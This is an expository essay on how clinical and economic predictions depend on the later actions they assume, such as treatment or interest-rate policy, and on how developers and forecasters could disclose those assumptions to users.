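Hospitals often try a model in a few units first, but success there can be misleading. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how wrong a model can be about a population if both the population and the training sample react to its predictions. It assumes a limit on how far these reactions can shift the data, but lets the sample and the population react differently. In the worst case, the reactions make the predictions come true in the sample but false in the population.

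Suppose a score puts the risk of death at 40% for patients whose risk is 40% without treatment and 10% with it. In the pilot units, doctors take the score as a reason not to treat these patients, so 40% die and the score looks perfectly calibrated. In other units, doctors take it as a reason to treat them all, and 10% die. The theory shows that such a reversal is possible, but not how often it happens.

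Rodemann and colleagues also prove that their guarantees about everyone else weaken as more people in the sample react, as when a pilot changes its participants' lives. They illustrate this with 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012, of whom 1,816 (3%) changed in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. With 95% confidence, a retrained model's error on the original population would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.3, on a scale where always guessing 50% gives an error of 0.69. Of that margin, 0.29 comes from the changes in the sample and 0.01 from its limited size. This is only an illustration, because a real application would need records of past predictions, which are usually missing.

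If the sample and the population both react, the model from before any retraining has the strongest guarantee. Retraining rounds can still help estimate how many people in the population will react. Treatment records can also show the direction of the reaction. In the example, well before anyone could compare the death rates, the records would show that the pilot doctors treated nobody and the others treated everybody.

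## Telling users what is assumed about their own control

In the pilot example, two groups of doctors read the same 40% and did opposite things, because nobody had told them that 40% was the risk *without* treatment. A few words of explanation beside the score might have saved some of the patients. An explanation like this is easy to add, but the developer has to know what to write.

### Six things to disclose

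The entries below are an example of a full disclosure for the pneumonia score. They use the invented death rates from the first section for a patient with asthma.

| What to disclose | Pneumonia score, patient with asthma |
| --- | --- |
| Which later actions matter | Intensive care |
| Who controls them | The emergency doctor asks for a bed, and the intensive care unit grants or refuses it |
| What the prediction assumes about them | 90% of such patients go to intensive care |
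| Where and when people acted that way | 78 American hospitals, 1987 and 1988 |
| How the outcome changes otherwise, and how well anyone knows this | 5% die in intensive care and 25% on a ward, if confounding is small; nobody knows the figure at home |
| Which decisions the prediction cannot support | Whether to send the patient home or to an ordinary ward |

The first row is harder to fill in than it looks, because an action can change a prediction without acting directly on the predicted outcome. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario*, a study of prostate cancer, points out that a treatment can do this through a competing event. For example, a drug that prevents fatal heart attacks gives a slow cancer more years in which to progress. The study also found that developers need to account for treatment strategies that change over time, so the fourth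 row needs dates as well as places.

Which numbers a reader needs depends on how much control they have over the action. For example, the 78-year-old man with pneumonia went to intensive care in 63% of his simulated futures. His family cannot order an intensive care bed, so they can use the 63% much as they would use a weather forecast. The specialist who decides on admissions needs the risk with intensive care and the risk without it, but has little use for the probability of her own decision. The ward doctor, who can request a bed but not grant one, needs all three numbers.

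The fifth row should give the source of its figures, since a trial and hospital records deserve different amounts of trust. In a *Precision psychiatry* commentary on psychiatric models, Seyedsalehi warns that expert knowledge can make it more plausible that an analysis has dealt with confounding but cannot guarantee it.

For the last row, a general warning is better than nothing, but a doctor will find it easier to act on one that names the decision, such as "do not use this score to send patients home". The review *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* gives a general warning against treating the prognostic models in its field as validated tools for choosing a treatment.

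### The estimand as a label

The prediction estimand, which Luijken and colleagues used to plan a model for women in labour, can also serve as a label on a finished model. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* traces the idea of an estimand to an addendum to ICH E9, an international guideline on the statistics of clinical trials. Drug trials need estimands because "the effect of the drug" is ambiguous when some patients stop taking the drug or switch to another, and predictions are ambiguous for much the same reason.

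Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to write down the estimand when they plan a model and share it with the model's users. Besides the usual details, the estimand should state the treatment conditions under which the predictions hold. If these are "current care", it should define that care. If the model is meant to support a decision, it should name the option each prediction refers to. Developers should also report how people in the data came to receive the treatment and how the analysis handled that treatment.

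Here are two estimands for a score like QRISK3:

| | Risk under current care | Risk without statins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | Adults in England with no cardiovascular disease who take no statins | The same |
| Moment | A visit to the family doctor | The same |
| Outcome | Cardiovascular disease within ten years | The same |
| Later treatment | Statins as often as doctors prescribed them from 1998 to 2015 | No statins for ten years |
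| A suitable use | Estimating how many cases a practice will see | Deciding whether to take statins |

The definitions differ only in the row for later treatment, so if a paper leaves that row out, readers can't tell which risk they have been given, even if it reports everything else. They can't work it out from the model's accuracy either. In the results for women, Sperrin and colleagues give the same average calibration error, 0.1 percentage points, for an ordinary model and for one that predicts the risk without blood-pressure tablets. Any developer could add a column like the one in their results table, which labels each model by its estimand, with entries such as "No antihypertensive use" and "Continue on current interventions".

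Van Geloven and colleagues also give advice that affects whom the label covers. They say the population should consist of patients who face the decision and for whom every option is possible, and that the prediction should be made at the time of the decision.

Such labels are still uncommon. *A decision-analytical perspective on incorporating multiple outcomes* found that developers of models with several outcomes rarely state which type of risk they are targeting, which is simpler to state than an assumption about later treatment. "Current care" is also hard to define, because one sentence can't describe the habits of hundreds of practices. An action model offers a practical substitute, such as a dated table of treatment rates for a few kinds of patients. A doctor can learn more from this table than from the words "usual care", and she can compare it with her own practice.

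### What reporting standards and laws require

TRIPOD+AI is the main checklist for papers on clinical prediction models. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in *TRIPOD+AI statement* that such models serve mainly to support clinical decisions, including whether to start a treatment. Two of the checklist's 52 sub-items mention treatment. One calls for details of any treatments received and how the developers handled them, "if relevant", and the other lists treatments among the participant characteristics to report. No sub-item covers the later treatment under which the predictions hold.

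Suppose a paper on QRISK3 stated that 8.8% of patients started statins during the study and that the model does not account for this. The statement would satisfy the checklist, but a doctor who read it could still mistake the score for a patient's risk without statins.

In the title of their published response to TRIPOD+AI, van Amsterdam, Cinà, Didelez and colleagues say that prognostic models for decision support should be reported with the treatments they target and the changes developers expect in treatment decisions. The first requirement overlaps with the estimand, but to meet the second, developers must also predict their own influence. Developers of a statin score might have to write that they expect doctors to prescribe statins more often to patients with a risk above 10% and less often to those below it. A reader could then see that the treatment policy after release will differ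 from the policy in the data.

*Uses and pitfalls with AI for decision support* (2024), a set of lecture slides from the same research group at University Medical Center Utrecht, quotes TRIPOD+AI on starting treatment and warns against treating accuracy as enough evidence of safety. The slides recommend giving the model to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients, as Cooper and colleagues suggested for pneumonia in 1997. They add that such a trial does not show whether the model predicted anything sensible, so it cannot replace a disclosure. For cancer, *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) argued that neither validation guidelines nor the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for endorsing risk models protects patients from models that are accurate but harmful.

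*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool for judging a model's quality, sets out 34 questions, none of which mentions treatment. Assessors also judge whether the participants, inputs and outcome match their intended use. This check would identify the problem with the ECMO models, whose data left out patients still awaiting a decision. It would probably miss the problem with QRISK3, whose participants, inputs and outcome all fit the decision about statins. The only mismatch is in the later treatment, which the tool has no heading for.

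A *model facts label* is a one-page summary for clinicians, laid out somewhat like a medicine label. Sendak, Gao and colleagues proposed it in 2020, and van Geloven and colleagues cite it when they ask developers to communicate the estimand to users. The table compares it with the two research standards.

| To disclose | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI | Model facts label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which later actions matter | Treatments received, "if relevant" | No | No |
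| Who controls them | Intended users only | No | No |
| What the prediction assumes | How the analysis handled treatment | No | No |
| Where and when | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Outcome under the alternatives | No | No | No |
| Decisions it cannot support | Intended purpose only | Left to the assessor | Yes, as warnings |

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (September 2026) suggests that developers trace where the key inputs come from and explain how they relate to clinical judgement and routine care. This would expose a sepsis model that relies on doctors' orders. But because it covers only actions taken before the prediction, it would not reveal that a low predicted risk assumes the patient will be treated afterwards.

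US rules on medical software do not specifically require makers to disclose which treatment a prediction assumes. A 2024 federal rule known as HTI-1 required makers of certified health-record software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, uses to avoid and how relevant the training data are to the place of use. The assumed treatment is not among them. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping the requirement. A separate law exempts some decision software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The statute does not mention the assumed treatment, although a doctor who does not know it can hardly review that basis.

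The European Union's medical device regulation requires instructions to state the intended purpose, patients and users. The AI Act will require instructions for high-risk systems to cover accuracy and foreseeable misuse that could endanger health. Withholding treatment from a "low-risk" patient is an easily foreseeable misuse, so a regulator could read the Act as requiring a warning, although no article explicitly requires one.

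Even a careful disclosure can get lost between the developer and the doctor. De Kanter, Vernooij and colleagues (2026) found that when clinical guidelines recommend a prediction model, the recommendation typically departs from the model's intended use in some way. Developers also encourage broad use. Slides from a seminar at ViCBiostat, an Australian biostatistics centre, cite a review of papers on COVID-19 models in which 64% of the papers recommended their model for treatment decisions. The most important part of a disclosure should therefore appear wherever the prediction does.

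### Forecasters whose readers control the outcome

Official economic forecasters face the same problem because some of their readers control much of what they forecast. The US Congressional Budget Office, for example, projects the federal deficit for Congress, which sets taxes and spending. Its baseline assumes that current laws generally stay the same. The office presents the baseline as a benchmark for measuring a bill's effects, not as a forecast of what Congress will do.

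The convention makes the assumed action clear but doesn't show how unlikely that action may be. Many of the tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were to expire at the end of 2025, so the CBO's baseline counted the extra revenue, although both parties wanted to keep at least some of the cuts. In May 2024 the CBO estimated separately that extending the expiring provisions would add about $4.6 trillion to deficits over ten years.

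Measured against current law, the Senate's 2025 tax and spending bill would have added about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years. Senate leaders instead used a baseline in which the expiring tax cuts continued, which lowered the estimate to about $0.5 trillion without changing the bill or the deficits that would follow from it. The "current law" baseline also departs from the law. The rules require the CBO to assume that Social Security will keep paying full benefits after its trust fund runs out, although the law would then limit payments to the money coming in.

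A central bank is one of the users of its own inflation forecasts. It sets interest rates based on them, and inflation depends on those rates. Central banks have dealt with this in several ways.

| Assumed interest rates | Where | What this makes clear | What it hides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rates stay where they are | Main forecasts of the Bank of England until 2004 and the European Central Bank until 2006 | What happens if the bank leaves rates alone | What the bank is likely to do |
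| Rates follow market expectations | The same two banks afterwards | What happens if investors are right about rates | Whether the bank agrees with investors |
| Rates follow the bank's own published path | New Zealand since 1997, Norway since 2005, Sweden since 2007 | What the bank expects to do | How readily it would change course |
| Each policymaker assumes the rates he or she considers appropriate | US Federal Reserve | What each policymaker favours | What will happen under the policy they jointly adopt |

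The Federal Reserve's convention is the easiest to misread. Suppose one policymaker thinks an interest rate of 3% will bring inflation down to 2%, while another thinks this will take a rate of 5%. Both forecast 2% inflation, even though they disagree about how the economy works. If the committee settles on 4%, neither forecast applies. When the Fed releases the projections, it does not show which inflation forecast goes with which interest rate, so readers cannot tell when matching forecasts hide a disagreement like this.

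In November 2022, the Bank of England came closer to giving a separate prediction for each action. It had just raised its interest rate to 3%, and investors expected about 5.25% by the following autumn. The Bank forecast that inflation in three years would be 0% if the rate followed investors' expectations and 0.8% if it stayed at 3%. Both figures were below the 2% target, so readers could infer that the Bank thought investors expected rates to rise too far. Stating the assumed policy made the forecast easier to interpret but didn't make it more accurate. The rate did reach 5.25% in August 2023, yet inflation in late 2025 was above 3%.

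After the high inflation of those years, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His April 2024 report recommended putting less emphasis on the central forecast, which relies on market rates that the committee may not endorse. It also recommended dropping the Bank's fan charts, which show a range of possible outcomes as shaded bands, and publishing alternative scenarios. The scenarios were meant partly to help the public understand how policymakers would respond to different events. By May 2025 the Bank was publishing two scenarios alongside its main forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation.

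Bernanke left open whether the Bank should publish its own expected path for rates, as Norway and Sweden do. A published path would remove the mismatch with market expectations. The usual objection is that households and investors may take the path as a promise, which would make it awkward for the committee to change its mind.

### Whether to show people their own expected choice

Showing a doctor that she is 95% likely to give a treatment raises a similar objection. The figure may make it look as if somebody has already made the decision, or as if the software recommends the treatment. But without it, she cannot tell that patient B's 4% risk depends on treatment.

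Philosophers have long argued about whether people should predict their own choices. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, starts from an argument by Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi. Suppose you are deciding whether to get up, and you judge that you will probably stay in bed. That probability is not a reason to stay in bed, because you can overturn it by getting up. It is not a reason to get up either, because getting up would make it wrong. White accepts this argument for the choice you are making now. By the same argument, a 95% chance that the doctor will treat B gives her no reason to treat him.

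However, the 95% in an action model describes what other doctors did for similar patients. It can be evidence that they had good reasons, and a doctor about to do something that only one colleague in twenty has done should probably ask why. But the evidence is weak, since the treatment may be a harmless routine, as it was for patient C. The display should make clear that the figure is a record of other people's decisions.

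Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, disagrees with philosophers who think that a confident prediction of your own choice interferes with making it. In one of her examples, a close friend is certain that you will adopt a child. You trust the friend and become certain too, but you have not yet decided. You do not need to forget the prediction as you work through the reasons and come to see them as your friend predicted. You might just conclude that your friend knows you well.

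She distinguishes whether an outcome is certain from whether it is *impervious*, meaning that nothing you decide will affect it. A percentage can blur the two. A genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever you do is impervious but uncertain. The adoption is certain but not impervious, because it happens only if you decide on it. It therefore makes sense to plan around the genetic condition, but not to wait for the adoption to happen. A screen that shows "death 4%" above "treatment 95%" in the same type can lead the reader to treat both as facts about the patient, although the patient decides whether to have the treatment.

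According to Hieronymi, the trouble arises when people predict that they will do something other than what they think best. Such cases matter for long-range risks, which depend on a patient's later choices. White's example is a man who would like to phone his mother on Mother's Day but expects that he would say something cruel if he did. Berislav Marušić would object that the man is evading responsibility by treating a choice that is up to him as something to predict from evidence. White replies that the man can accept full responsibility for what he would say and still admit that he cannot settle it in advance. He may reasonably send an email instead.

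But White does not accept every use of such predictions. He contrasts the email with a dieter who eats a pizza today because he expects to abandon the diet anyway. The email helps avoid hurting the mother, which is why a kind phone call was the best option, whereas the pizza serves only a pleasure that the dieter already had good reason to give up. White therefore proposes an "anti-opportunism constraint", under which an expected failure can justify a second-best option only for reasons that do not count against the best one. Under this constraint, a patient who expects to forget daily tablets may ask for a monthly injection, but may not use that expectation as an excuse to skip today's tablet.

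White also describes a case that his constraint does not settle. Patty is giving up smoking but keeps a nearly full packet, because she will probably relapse and would then save $10. Saving money doesn't conflict with quitting, but having cigarettes in the house makes quitting harder. An app that showed her how often people like her relapse might encourage this reasoning. It would do less harm if it also showed her how much less often people relapse when they throw their cigarettes away.

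These arguments concern what people ought to do with a prediction, but experiments suggest that how a choice is presented affects what people actually do. In *Default Options in Advance Directives*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) gave 132 seriously ill patients one of three forms about end-of-life care. With no option ticked in advance, 61% chose comfort-focused care. The share was 77% when that option was already ticked and 43% when life-prolonging care was. The shares differed even though patients could change the tick and the decision was very important to them.

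In a study published in 1980, Sherman tested whether predicting their own behaviour changes what people do. He asked one group by phone whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity if someone asked. About 48% predicted that they would. When a caller later made the request, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had not made a prediction, so making the prediction made people more likely to agree. Neither experiment showed anyone a machine's forecast of their next action. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, some doctors dropped a plan after seeing that few colleagues had chosen it. Together, these findings make the worry credible, but they don't show how large the effect would be on a ward.

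Hiding the assumption is still worse than stating it when hiding it can lead a doctor to withhold a treatment that works. The wording and order can reduce the side effects of stating it. A user who controls the action should see the risks under each option first, then the treatment rate in the past tense, as something other doctors did. A plain forecast of the action is appropriate for a user who does not control it, such as a relative or a hospital planner.

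### Two disclosures for patient B

Patient B's low score rests on a treatment that nearly all similar patients received. A sentence for the screen could read:

> The risk of death is 4% with usual care, which included the treatment for 95% of similar patients. Among those patients, 3% of the treated and 23% of the few untreated died, so this score is not a reason to withhold the treatment.

The sentence describes what happened to two groups of past patients. It does not mean that treatment would lower B's own risk from 23% to 3%. The same template would distinguish B from patients A and C, who have the same score as B. If every score carried the final warning, doctors would soon stop reading it. A hospital could show it only when a patient's two risks differ widely, or when there are too few untreated patients to tell whether they do.

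The documentation has room for the sources and the doubts. The hospitals, dates and counts here are invented to fit B's figures:

> This score estimates an adult's risk of dying in hospital, 24 hours after admission. It assumes that doctors give the treatment as often as they did at twelve hospitals between 2021 and 2024. The doctor decides whether to offer it, the patient can refuse it, and staff shortages can delay or prevent it. In patient B's risk group, 1,900 of 2,000 patients received the treatment, and 57 of them died (3%; 95% range 2.3–3.9%). Of the 100 who did not, 23 died (23%; 16–32%). These ranges cover chance only. B's risk without the treatment is lower than 23% if doctors withheld it mainly from patients who were already dying, and higher if they withheld it from patients who looked well. No trial has compared the two options. Hospitals can use the score to estimate how many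 patients will die under present practice, but they should not use it to withhold, delay or ration the treatment. They should also compare their own treatment rate with the 95% every three months. If it falls to 85%, about 6% of this group can be expected to die instead of 4%, if the two death rates stay the same.
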